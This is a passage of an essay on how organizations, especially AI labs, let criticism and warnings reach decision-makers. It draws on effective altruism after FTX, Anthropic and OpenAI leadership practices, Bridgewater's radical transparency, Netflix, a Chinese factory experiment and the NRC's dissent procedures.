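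ConcernedEAs stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, funding and social standing. They acknowledged that prominent funders had said they valued pluralism, but wanted "costly signals" that public criticism was safe before giving their names. A new grant to a severe critic would be such a signal, but a general assurance would not, because a funder gives up nothing by offering one. Their fear doesn't establish that funders punish critics, and their anonymity makes this harder to check.

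The reaction was fairly open. The group reported in *Preamble to the Preamble* (2023) that very prominent members had emailed them and were willing to discuss concrete actions. In *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, Young (2023) invited readers to propose reforms and vote on each one separately, reasoning that leaders would respond better to short proposals with visible support. Other readers asked for more specific criticism. One argued, in the discussion of *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, that a general warning about conflicts of interest would have had more effect if it had plainly said that cryptocurrency was bad.

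Few movements invite criticism as actively as effective altruism. The charity evaluator GiveWell and the career advice group 80,000 Hours keep public lists of their mistakes. In 2022 a contest offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism. The same year GiveWell paid $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, whose researchers had pointed out that GiveWell's estimate for deworming programs ignored how the benefits might fade. GiveWell agreed and said that accounting for this would have led it to recommend somewhat less money for deworming.

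This is good evidence that criticism can change a decision. But this criticism was about the easiest kind to accept, because the critics disputed a number in a published model and accused nobody of bad character. A junior employee with doubts about a major donor has no published number to dispute and risks much more by speaking up.

### Reforms after the collapse

Effective Ventures made larger changes, but more in response to the collapse of FTX than to criticism. Zach Robinson wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the organization's British and American boards had begun to discuss reforms before the collapse but took few significant steps until afterwards. They then hired chief executives, set up background checks on large donors, and rewrote the whistleblowing policy to reduce the fear of speaking up. Every board member was replaced over the following years, and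 the boards eventually decided to close Effective Ventures and make its projects independent.

The organization also temporarily restricted what staff and board members could say publicly, on legal advice. MacAskill had a blog post ready by March 2023, but the law firm investigating the links with FTX strongly opposed publishing it, in case it influenced other witnesses. He gave his account in April 2024, about 17 months after the collapse. Some of this caution was reasonable, but for more than a year it left a community used to arguing in public without the account it most wanted.

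According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, the law firm's investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, and the organization did not publish the details. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets after FTX failed. Neither finding shows whether leaders should have acted on the earlier warnings. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* called for a public inquiry by outsiders and reported that Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board, said some leaders had ignored warning signs.

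West drew a different lesson, which was to rely less on people noticing and reporting warning signs. He wanted checks that run whether or not anyone has complained. The new background checks on donors do this, so they don't depend on someone raising doubts about a friend. They might not have caught Bankman-Fried, though, since FTX had audited accounts and had satisfied major investors.

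## Stated norms and leaders' routines at AI labs

In a lab with thousands of staff, few people know the chief executive well enough to warn him about a problem informally. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI try to make up for this, mainly by talking to the whole staff and writing where anyone can reply. Most of what outsiders know about these habits comes from the leaders themselves or from people who have worked for them. Their accounts are good evidence of what the leaders intend, but weak evidence that bad news reaches them.

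### Published values and hiring for them

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists seven company values. The sixth describes a "high-trust, low-ego" organization whose members communicate "kindly and directly, assuming good intentions even in disagreement". The seventh is that nobody is a bystander to the mission.

A norm like this could make it easier to speak up. A new hire who reads that the company expects directness may worry less that an objection will sound rude, and a manager who has read the same page may be less likely to take it as an attack. John and colleagues found that people disliked a messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well, so assuming good intentions should help.

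Kindness and directness can conflict, since some people withhold bad news to be kind. Assuming good intentions also makes it awkward to report that a colleague broke a rule on purpose. Written encouragement to speak up can fail completely. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, quoted the agency's posters about speaking up in an email about *Columbia*, but he never sent it.

Anthropic also screens for its values when it hires. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth*, Anthropic's president says this screening is as important as ever during rapid growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there only about nine months. On that estimate, interviews recently introduced many staff to the culture.

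The effect on candor probably depends on what the interviewers ask. Asking candidates about a time they told their boss he was wrong selects for people who speak up, but asking why they care about the company's mission may select for people who already agree with the leadership. Hiring such people would make the company more uniform, much as Yudkowsky thought groups become more uniform when doubters leave.

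### Talking to everyone at once

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends a third to 40% of his time on the company's culture. Anthropic then had about 2,500 people, too many to talk to one by one. So every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour, in a talk staff call a "Dario Vision Quest". He brings a three- or four-page document on topics such as new models, products and world politics, says what he and the other leaders think, and then answers questions.

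Amodei has a Slack channel where he comments on what he sees in the company, including concerns that staff raise in internal surveys. He said he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth and acknowledging problems, without the defensive "corpo speak" that is often necessary in public statements.

He contrasted this direct contact with passing messages down a chain "six levels deep". In Williamson's model, if each of six steps preserves 90% of a message, 53% reaches the bottom. A talk to everyone avoids that loss, and it takes an hour whether 25 people listen or 25,000. This partly answers an objection in the blog post *Mission as Management* that a chief executive can't keep up this effort in a company ten times as large.

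The objection is stronger for information that has to pass from employees to leaders. If Amodei answered ten questions at each talk, he would answer 260 a year. That would have been about three a year for each employee when Anthropic had 85 of them, but with 5,300 it would be about one every 20 years.

Staff therefore learn a good deal about what Amodei thinks from his candor, but candor alone doesn't ensure that he learns when a test has failed. It may help indirectly, if people who hear him admit a problem conclude that they can admit one too. In Coutifaris and Grant's experiment, teams felt safer a year after their leaders shared criticism they had received. Frankness about strategy or competitors may not have that effect. Amodei comes closer to what those leaders did when he writes about a complaint from a survey, and answering the complaint also shows staff that raising it wasn't futile.

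A leader who speaks frankly to everyone can also distort what staff tell him. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as writing in November 2026 that Amodei's output "has established a constellation of beliefs". In Prendergast's theory, the analyst starts shading his report toward his manager's guess once he has a rough idea of it, and Anthropic's staff hear their chief executive's views every two weeks. Amodei could reduce this pressure by keeping his expectations about a particular test to himself until the testers have reported.

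### Open writing on Slack

Other Anthropic employees also write for the whole company, as Amodei does. Amol Avasare, the head of growth, told Lenny's Newsletter in 2026 that every employee has a "notebook" channel on Slack, which works like a private Twitter feed. People post what they are working on and what they think, and colleagues from any department can follow them. A researcher can mention an odd test result there, and someone five levels up, or on another team that has seen the same thing, can read it that day without her manager having to pass it on.

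Avasare said the company encourages staff to argue with Amodei in public. After one all-staff meeting, an employee wrote in Amodei's notebook channel that they hadn't appreciated how he had put something, and a big debate followed. If such objections are common and nobody suffers for them, they could also help quieter people speak up, because a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. But this is one anecdote from a senior manager who plainly admires the company. It also concerned something Amodei had said, which is probably easier to challenge than an expensive release.

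Leaders also use the notebooks to share their own views with staff. Avasare described them as a way to "scale your beliefs and views" and keep a fast-growing company from drifting. He had recently posted about being comfortable leaving money on the table, so that new engineers would learn that his team doesn't chase every dollar. This may protect safety work from commercial pressure, but learning what their leaders believe won't necessarily make newcomers more willing to contradict those beliefs.

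Even if people write candidly, somebody has to read what they write. If 5,300 employees each post 100 words a day, reading one day's posts at 240 words a minute takes about 37 hours. If only one in ten employees posts, it still takes nearly four hours. Anthropic's staff already have little attention to spare. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

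AI could also do some of the reading. Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Growth (Anthropic)* mentions that Avasare uses Cowork, one of Anthropic's AI tools, to find teams on Slack that are working at cross purposes. A similar search might connect three odd results that three managers had each dismissed. It would still miss doubts that nobody wrote down, and people may write more guardedly if they know their bosses are using software to check their posts.

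A company can be open on Slack and secretive elsewhere. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) called Anthropic "a massive organization with many silos and secrets", but he worked there in 2022 and 2023 and said he knows very little about it now.

### Calvin French-Owen's year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, who helped launch OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described the company's rapid growth in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). It had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. By then he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. He wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including reporting lines and the way the company communicates.

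OpenAI ran almost entirely on Slack, and French-Owen received about ten emails while he was there. Top executives regularly joined in, so an engineer could see what they thought and reply. But the company divided Slack into several workspaces with different permissions, and he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He attributed the secrecy to outside scrutiny. He regularly read news in the press before the company announced it to staff.

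French-Owen also found that good ideas could come from anywhere. People started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. This is decent evidence that junior staff could pursue ideas, but weaker evidence that their warnings would be heeded, because an engineer can show that an idea works by building it, while a tester who thinks a release is dangerous has to persuade somebody else to stop. He also noted that problems people considered boring or "solved" probably wouldn't get worked on, which could be bad for routine work such as repeating last month's safety tests.

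French-Owen left OpenAI on good terms and thought he might return, so he had some reason to be polite. He still criticized the company for publishing too little of its safety work, and he warned that the experience of working there varied widely between teams.

### When a post to staff leaks

Amodei told Patel that leaders can be "entirely unfiltered" with people they trust. A few weeks later, one of his posts to staff showed how damaging that can be. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War over its refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Amodei wrote the post within hours of learning that the government would stop using Anthropic's products and that OpenAI had made its own deal with the department. Nolan reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (2026) that Amodei called OpenAI's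 staff "gullible" in the post. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the post jeopardized negotiations with the government when it leaked.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the tone of a post that he said was six days old and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Quick, honest reactions often don't reflect such views, so staff who value unfiltered posts have to remember that a frank statement may only be what the chief executive thought in a bad moment.

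Growth makes leaks more likely even if each new employee is as trustworthy as the last. If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a given post, the chance that somebody leaks it is below 1% with 85 staff, 22% with 2,500, and 41% with 5,300. Leaders therefore have good reason to write more blandly as their company grows. Amodei was still writing long Slack memos and giving twice-monthly talks in November, according to the Washington Post article, but outsiders can't tell whether he has become more guarded in them.

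### Google's all-staff meetings

Google went further and cut back its all-staff meeting, TGIF. For years, employees had been able to vote on questions there and put them directly to executives, according to 9to5Google's *Google moving away from weekly 'TGIF' company-wide meetings following leaks* (2019). In November 2019 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told roughly 100,000 employees that from 2020 TGIF would be monthly and cover only products and business strategy.

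Pichai gave several reasons for cutting back TGIF meetings. He said a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside Google after every meeting had damaged TGIF as a "forum for candid conversations", Fox Business reported in *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*. According to Engadget's *Google scales back town hall meetings following leaks* (2019), he also said the share of staff who watched had fallen from 80% to 25% over a decade, partly because the company had grown. He thought combining product news with other issues served neither purpose well, and promised separate town halls on important workplace issues.

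Some employees saw the change as another obstacle to raising concerns with executives, according to a Washington Post report that NDTV republished. Google had recently reminded staff of its rules on "need to know" documents and put two employees on leave while it investigated them. One had allegedly opened and shared restricted documents after a warning. Google said it had not put either employee on leave just for opening one document. Critics and management could both have been right, because leaks make executives less candid and restrictions make employees more suspicious, which may lead to more leaks.

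The case doesn't show how much of the cutback was due to size. Google kept the meetings going until it was almost twenty times as large as Anthropic is now, so a company of 5,300 people can probably sustain them if it wants to. Even without leaks, TGIF's voting system favored questions that many people cared about, so a question about a flaw in a safety test that only 12 people understood would lose to one about pay.

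Google DeepMind, METR and the UK AI Security Institute don't appear to have published comparable accounts of how their leaders invite disagreement. Neither does Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. They may have good routines that nobody has described.

### Disagree and commit

Amazon and other companies try to prevent endless argument about decisions with a rule called "disagree and commit". Staff argue before a decision is made, and afterwards everyone helps carry it out, including those who opposed it.

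OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach without using the phrase. It welcomes "robust and good faith" debate, then asks employees who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision-makers meant well, reasoned soundly and heard a real debate first. If they did, OpenAI holds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The policy still asks staff to raise safety concerns, through separate reporting channels if necessary, and requires managers to listen and to support people who speak up when they are "unsure or uncomfortable". This support contradicts the learned rule that nobody should speak without solid data.

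This is mostly sensible. A lab whose staff reopen every lost argument will struggle to finish anything, and a manager who hears the same objection repeatedly may stop listening to the person raising it. Staff can also use the three questions to identify failures. When Linda Ham stopped the request for pictures of *Columbia* without asking the engineers why they wanted them, Rocha could have said that there had been no meaningful debate.

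But employees often can't answer the questions. For example, the researcher whose extra attempts raised a model's score from 20% to 45% might report this and later hear that the company will release the model. She may not know which score the executives saw, and they may have reasoned well from the wrong one.

Commitment can also hide disagreement from the next level up. If seven teams of eight people each recommend a release over the objections of three members of each team, the executive above them may not learn that 21 people disagreed. Although every team followed the rule, the executive then thinks everyone is confident.

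If the researcher finds a week later that the model needs only three attempts to pass the 40% threshold, her colleagues may think she is just continuing an argument she lost. Her team lead can prevent this by saying, when he makes the decision, that he'll reconsider if three attempts turn out to be enough. She can then help with the release while still believing it is a mistake, and when she reports the result, she is giving him information he asked for.

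French-Owen's account suggests that a company can commit fully to a decision and still reconsider it. He wrote that OpenAI went "all in" once it had chosen a direction but changed course quickly when it learned something new. He was mostly describing product work, where a company can usually reverse a bad decision. It can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so a warning raised after the company has committed may come too late to help.

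### How a lab could test its routines

The few outside checks on Anthropic are less flattering than its leaders' descriptions. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. Five people can't represent a staff of more than 5,000, and a company can lose some of its concern for safety while its staff still speak freely. But their accounts are a reason to seek stronger evidence than testimonials.

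A lab could start with its own Slack messages, which are dated. It could take 20 serious flaws in its tests or safeguards, including some that outside reviewers found, and look up when anyone first wrote about each one and when the decision-maker first read about it. Suppose staff had written about 14 of the flaws before the decision, but the decision-maker had seen only five of those warnings. Because the other nine warnings didn't reach the decision-maker, the lab would need to improve how people read and pass on messages. For the six flaws nobody had written about before the decision, it would have to ask staff privately whether they had noticed the flaw and kept quiet.

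The lab could test the all-staff talks more directly by collecting anonymous questions before a randomly chosen half of them and taking only live questions at the rest. After each talk, the chief executive would write down anything he learned from the questions that changed a decision.

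## Companies that require candor: Bridgewater, Netflix and others

Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI encourage disagreement, but employees are unlikely to get into trouble for keeping a doubt to themselves. Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund in Connecticut, forbids employees from keeping criticism to themselves. According to its statement on its culture, "no one has the right to hold a critical opinion without speaking up". Ray Dalio founded the firm in 1975 and built it into the world's largest hedge fund, with about 1,500 employees at one point. He called his approach radical transparency, meaning that the company requires open criticism and lets staff see most internal information.

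### From the recording to the vote

Under Dalio, Bridgewater recorded its meetings. As Kegan, Lahey and colleagues report in *An Everyone Culture*, every employee could listen to any recording that didn't contain confidential client information. When two managers discussed an absent employee, somebody would usually tell her so she could check what they had said. The firm's lawyers objected to the recording at first. Greg Jensen, then co-chief executive, said Bridgewater had since used the tapes as evidence in several lawsuits and won every case.

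If each of 1,500 people spent ten hours a week in meetings of five, the firm would have recorded 3,000 hours of meetings a week, enough to occupy 75 full-time listeners. Nobody could listen to all of that, so alerting the absent employee probably mattered more than keeping the archive.

People also scored one another during meetings, on an iPad app called the Dot Collector. "You get scored every time you open your mouth," a later co-chief executive said in The Profile's *Bridgewater Co-CEO Mark Bertolini on the Value of ‘Radical Transparency’*. Each person gave ratings about 15 times a week on some 75 attributes, including "Willing to Touch the Nerve", according to FA Magazine. With 1,500 staff, that comes to more than a million ratings a year. The results went onto each person's "baseball card", a profile that colleagues could look up.

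Bridgewater also kept a log of mistakes. In his 2017 book *Principles*, Dalio recalls that his head of trading once forgot to place a client's trade, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. Rather than fire him, Dalio set up an error log, where staff had to record each mistake, how serious it was and who was responsible. Staff could log a mistake without getting into trouble, but they would be in serious trouble if they hid one. This makes hiding a mistake riskier than logging one, as long as the firm catches enough of the hidden ones. If it catches one in ten, the penalty for hiding a mistake has to be more than ten times as bad as the embarrassment of logging it.

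The team then discussed what about the person had led to the mistake. Kegan and colleagues describe such a discussion about David, a junior employee who had run a meeting with poor slides and defended them. His colleagues questioned him until he concluded that he had cared more about looking good than about the purpose of the meeting. Employees also had a "Pain Button" app for recording moments when criticism hurt, so they could discuss them later with the others involved.

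When people couldn't agree on a decision, they could vote. On his website, Principles, Dalio explains that the Dot Collector showed two results, a plain average and one that gave more weight to the votes of more credible people, which Bridgewater calls "believability weighting". People earn credibility on a subject by succeeding at it repeatedly and by explaining how they reached their conclusions. If the two results agreed, the group moved on. Otherwise it discussed the question again, and if that didn't settle it, the weighted result normally won. For some decisions, the person in charge could overrule the weighted vote after trying to resolve the dispute, though Dalio writes that he never went against it in forty years.

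Suppose seven people at an AI lab vote on whether a model is ready for release. Five vote yes and two vote no. The five have credibility scores in safety testing of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 14. The two who voted no ran the tests, and their scores are 9 and 8, for a total of 17. Weighted by credibility, the vote is 17 to 14 against release.

There is a mathematical case for voting this way. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a group choosing between two equally likely answers, if its members judge independently. Each vote should be weighted by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. If one 90% voter disagrees with five 60% voters, the 90% voter is slightly more likely to be right (54%). But if the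 group has overrated that voter, who is right only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 35%, and the group should have sided with the majority.

### The favorable account

Kegan and Lahey, who study adult development, argue that most people at work do a second, unpaid job of hiding their weaknesses, and that companies like Bridgewater free them from it. In one of their examples, Dalio told John Woody that he had a "chronic reliability issue". Woody rejected this at first but later traced the problem back to the age of eight, and he now thinks longer before promising anything. Being told directly was a real benefit, because many managers would have complained about Woody to others but not to him.

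When Woody said in the same conversation that he disagreed, Dalio replied, "That's your problem," although he was willing to discuss it. Woody came to accept the criticism. But if a company treats disagreement with criticism as defensiveness, an employee who is right will have trouble showing it.

In both David's case and Woody's, the criticism came from superiors or peers. A safety organization mostly needs criticism from subordinates to reach the people in charge. David also told his colleagues that he worried about pleasing whoever was in front of him, and that he was torn between going to law school and pleasing Dalio by staying. Admitting this took candor, but the recordings and ratings evidently hadn't stopped him from wanting to please Dalio.

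Shyam (2014) reposted an article in which the same researchers explain how they found Bridgewater. They asked their contacts for companies that built personal growth into daily work, learned of only about 20, and chose two that stood out. This method is good for finding vivid examples, but we can't learn from it how often the approach works, because companies that tried it and gave up would not have made the list.

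Bridgewater's leaders credited its investment returns to its culture. When Kegan and colleagues wrote about the firm, its main fund, Pure Alpha, had gained an average of 14% a year since 1991. But Burton (2023), in *A prior office romance disrupted the first year on the job*, reports that the fund gained only about 3.5% a year from the start of 2012 to late 2023. Dalio's system was in place through most of those weaker years, so the returns are poor evidence for it. Kegan and colleagues also mention that the firm carried out as much as 98% of its financial decisions automatically, using written rules. Frank arguments may have improved the rules, but they can't have had much direct effect on individual trades.

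### *The Fund* and Bridgewater's reply

Rob Copeland, a New York Times reporter, gave a much darker account in *The Fund* (2023). Fortune (2023) describes its opening scene, in which Dalio berates a pregnant senior executive while she weeps, then sends the recording to all employees and shows it to job candidates. If this is accurate, the recordings that let employees check on their managers also let the most powerful person in the firm humiliate someone in front of everybody. Axios' *Crying staff, strippers, filthy poems* (2023) summed up the book's answer to whether such treatment was necessary for the fund's returns as "a resounding 'no.'"

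Another allegation matters more for weighted voting. According to Business Insider's *Bridgewater rigged its famous 'believability weighting' system after founder Ray Dalio complained* (2023), Copeland writes that Dalio was unhappy that two employees had higher credibility scores than he did. A consultant working on the system then ordered a new rule that made Dalio the baseline in nearly all important categories, so that bad ratings from colleagues couldn't lower his score.

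Bridgewater denied this and called the book's overall narrative "ridiculous". Its lawyers wrote to the publisher that the firm calculated Dalio's ratings the same way as everyone else's and that employees could always inspect them. They also said that each category had its own credibility score, with no overall average. Dalio wrote in *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates* that Bridgewater had once turned Copeland down for a job, and that Copeland had relied on dismissed employees and made up dialogue.

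Copeland's sources may have had grudges and Bridgewater has a reputation to protect, so outsiders can't settle the dispute over the ratings without seeing the software. Burton found someone who confirmed part of another episode in the book, though Bridgewater denied Copeland's version of it.

Ratings could favor a founder even if nobody changed the code. An employee takes a risk by giving the founder a low score for reasoning, and colleagues may think she reasons well if she agrees with him. Prendergast described the same pressure in ordinary performance reviews, but here it also changes how much each person's vote counts. In the example of the seven voters, suppose colleagues find the two testers tiresome and lower each tester's rating by two points. The weighted vote becomes 14 to 13 for release, though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

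### Who left, and what changed after Dalio

Dalio has acknowledged that new employees left at an unusually high rate. According to FA Magazine's *Behind The Bridgewater Shakeup*, 21% left in their first year and another 10% in their second, but the rate fell to 3% by the fifth year. Chief Investment Officer's *Dalio* puts first-year departures higher, at a third of new hires. Even Jon Rubinstein, who had experience with a difficult boss after working for Steve Jobs for 16 years, left Bridgewater's top management after ten months.

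In reply to Copeland, Dalio pointed out that about a third of employees had stayed for more than ten years. Many of them probably liked working there. But Burton also mentions other reasons to stay, including good pay and non-compete clauses, which became stricter for senior executives. And because so many people left early, the veterans were mostly people who could tolerate the system.

Dalio gave up control in September 2022, when he transferred his voting rights to the board. *Ray Dalio is out at Bridgewater* (Schatzker, 2023) reported that changes to the culture had begun before then. The new chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, cut about 100 of roughly 1,300 jobs in 2023 to reduce costs and pay for new projects.

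Bridgewater kept radical transparency but revised its culture statement to deal more directly with power. Under the new statement, feedback from people with less power to people with more matters most because it faces more obstacles. Leaders have to find out whether staff are being honest with them, and it counts as a failure if people hold back for fear of a backlash. Staff should also avoid transparency that they think would do damage. The statement only describes intentions, but people who knew the old system well wrote it, and they apparently thought that ordering everyone to speak up had not been enough.

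An episode in 2023 suggests they had reason to worry. An executive who lost his position accused the company of favoritism and discrimination in choosing his replacements. A law firm investigated and found no merit in his claims, according to people familiar with the review. Other employees were also uneasy about how the changes looked, but Burton reports that they said so privately, to colleagues. Some staff thus talked behind the boss's back, which Bridgewater regarded as a lack of integrity.

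### Netflix before and after Qwikster

Netflix puts more emphasis on asking for objections before a decision. Its co-founder Reed Hastings adopted the practice after a failure in 2011. That summer Netflix raised the price of its combined DVD and streaming plan by 60%. In September, Hastings announced that the DVD business would become a separate service, Qwikster, with its own website and bills. Customers hated the idea and he dropped it within a month. Netflix lost about 800,000 American subscribers that quarter, partly because of the price increase.

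In *No Rules Rules* (2020), written with the business professor Erin Meyer, Hastings recalls that managers told him afterwards they had expected Qwikster to fail. One had kept quiet because Hastings was usually right. Others went along because everyone else seemed to, like the students in Asch's conformity experiments.

Netflix now expects people with a major proposal to "farm for dissent". They circulate a document for colleagues to comment on, or ask colleagues to score the idea from −10 to 10 and give their reasons. The person responsible then decides, without a vote. Objecting is easier when a colleague has asked for objections. The written reasons are more useful than the average score. Scores of 8, 8, 7 and −9 average 3.5, which looks like mild approval, but the −9 may come from the only person who has tried the product.

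Staff at Netflix also have to be frank while knowing that they could easily lose their jobs. Under the "keeper test", managers ask themselves whether they would fight to keep an employee who wanted to leave. If not, Netflix lets the employee go with generous severance pay. Netflix's 2024 culture memo includes a second question, whether the manager would hire the person again knowing what the manager knows now. Netflix concedes in the memo that the test can sound scary, and encourages staff to talk regularly with their managers about what is going well and what isn't.

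The keeper test could help candor if it removes managers who punish critics. But it also lets a manager dismiss someone simply because he wouldn't fight to keep her, so an employee who loses her job after criticizing him will find it hard to prove retaliation. If speaking up has an expected benefit of 2 for her and losing her job would do her 50 units of harm, she will keep quiet when she thinks speaking adds more than four percentage points to her risk of dismissal. Severance pay that halves the harm raises that limit to eight points. Hastings's own account can't show how often employees stay silent for this reason, because they would be unlikely to tell him.

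### A curtain around a production line

Neither Bridgewater nor Netflix compared its system with an alternative in an experiment. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) ran an experiment on the narrower question of what happens when managers can see less of their employees' work. He studied a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 workers. Managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, hat colors showed each person's job, and a whiteboard at each line showed its hourly output.

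Bernstein first had three students work on the lines for a month without telling their coworkers that they were researchers. Other workers taught them faster methods and told them to stop using them whenever a manager came near. One student estimated that a shortcut for attaching bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the official way. Workers often wrote perfect figures on the whiteboards because managers would come over to complain about any shortfall, and one worker always wrote down 240 units. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty.

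The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so workers earned nothing extra from the faster methods. They hid these methods mainly because explaining them was too much trouble. A nine-year veteran said that workers who found a better method didn't have the kind of data others wanted to see, so the learned rule that people need solid data before speaking up was a practical obstacle. Workers also expected outsiders to blame any problem on an unofficial method, even when the method was meant to fix that problem.

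Bernstein had planned to make the work more visible in the experiment. Then a worker remarked that her line could be much more productive with curtains around it, and he tested her idea instead. He randomly chose two of 16 lines, each with a day and a night shift, and the factory put curtains around them for five months. The table gives average output in defect-free units per hour.

| | Before | After | Change |
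|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or 11.5%. When Bernstein adjusts for lasting differences between lines, the estimates fall to roughly 7% to 8%. The gain probably didn't come from workers trying harder because they knew they were being studied. The night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and the crews that started on nights improved at least as much as those that started on days.

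Workers said the gain came in roughly equal parts from fixing small problems on the spot, trying new ideas, and no longer having to deal with interruptions or hide what they were doing. They tried 16 innovations in the first week. On one line, they copied down English error messages they couldn't read and had an engineering manager translate them, so they no longer had to stop and wait for help.

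The curtain made workers more open with each other but not with managers. Inside it, they showed the true output on computer monitors, but they moved the whiteboard outside and kept writing smoothed figures on it. After about a month, management's analysts noticed the improvement in the factory's computer records, and people came to see what the lines were doing differently.

Being watched can discourage experiments by making failure feel worse. Suppose a tester has an idea with a one-in-ten chance of exposing a flaw in a model, and she values success at 5. If she values failing alone at −0.1, her expected gain from trying it alone is 0.41. If she values failing in front of her manager at −1, she expects to lose 0.4 and won't try it. An audience can also affect honesty, as Bond and Anderson found with people delivering bad test results.

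Bernstein studied two curtained lines in one factory, and he couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output would fall again because the factory soon changed what it was making. He also cites research in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when faster colleagues could see them, so visibility doesn't always hurt performance. His experiment did not measure whether workers would warn managers about a serious problem.

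### What a safety organization could borrow

The easiest part of Bridgewater's system to copy is showing both the head count and the weighted count of a vote. Members of a release panel could each write down a vote before the discussion, then see both counts together. If the counts conflict, executives learn that the people who know the tests best disagree with most of the others, which a single recommendation would hide. The panel can still decide in its usual way.

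Deciding how much weight to give each person's vote is harder for an AI lab than for a hedge fund. Investors find out fairly soon whether their forecasts were right, but a model release may go well only by luck. A lab could base the weights on how accurately people make smaller predictions, such as a model's score when outside testers give it ten times as many attempts. If it can't collect enough of these predictions, equal votes are probably safer than weights based on colleagues' opinions of each other, which could reward people for agreeing with the founder.

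A lab that copied the whole system would also lose staff it may need. Dalio thought that up to 30% of people couldn't tolerate a place like Bridgewater, and a lab has no reason to assume these are its weaker researchers. Someone who can take harsh criticism won't necessarily criticize a superior, and a quiet tester who hates being scored may be the one who notices odd results. Bridgewater had trouble attracting engineers, partly because of its culture, and FA Magazine reported that this slowed the replacement of its old technology.

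Recordings could help an employee prove she had given a warning, but an archive open to thousands of people would be a serious leak risk for a lab. A lab could record only its final release meetings and let teams talk through half-formed doubts beforehand without being recorded.

Safety testers could also benefit from some of the privacy that helped the factory workers, but their results are harder to check. The factory could count working devices, whereas nobody outside a safety team can tell if it privately tried 12 versions of a test and reported only the most reassuring result. A lab could leave testers alone while they explore, then require them to list every version they ran when they report their results. Testers would have less reason to hide the failed versions if managers used the list to judge the result rather than the tester.

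## Procedures that give disagreement a place in decisions

A manager can thank an employee for an objection and then ignore it, and nobody above her may learn that anyone objected. Some organizations therefore have a formal procedure for people who think a decision is wrong even though it breaks no rule. The dissenter writes down the objection, and someone with authority has to answer it. A manager can still overrule the dissenter, but has to give reasons that others can check later.

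The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has one procedure for disagreeing with drafts and another for disagreeing with positions that are already official. It has published an unusual amount about how these procedures work and what staff think of them.

### Objecting to a draft

Many NRC documents need the agreement, or "concurrence", of several employees before a manager signs them. Under the agency's rules (NRC, 2020), employees can formally refuse to concur if they wrote or contributed to the draft, were assigned to review it, or are on the list of people who must agree.

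Suppose these rules applied to the researcher whose extra attempts raised a model's score from 20% to 45%, and a draft report gave only the 20% score. She would first have to discuss the omission informally, usually with her supervisor. If that didn't resolve it, she would fill in Section A of a form. According to the NRC description of the form, her supervisor comments in Section B, and the agency's evaluation and decision go in Section C. The form goes with the draft through the chain of managers who approve it, so they can all see the 45% score.

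Under older NRC instructions, the manager who was about to sign a document usually also ruled on objections to it. Since 2020, a senior executive above the signer has ruled on them, which is fairer because the signer has often already made up their mind.

The researcher could also ask to have her name taken off the document. Her supervisor would have to tell the signer about her disagreement, but nobody would have to evaluate it. Either way, she would still have to do her assigned work on the document, much as under "disagree and commit".

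### Objecting to an official position

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The rules that the NRC (2023) published set out these steps:

1. The filer describes the official position, the alternative and the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course. The filer also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest reviewers.
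2. A program manager screens the filing and may arrange a meeting to settle the matter informally.
3. A panel of experts who were not involved in the original decision reviews the objection and makes recommendations.
4. The head of the relevant office or region decides and explains the decision in writing.
5. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal.

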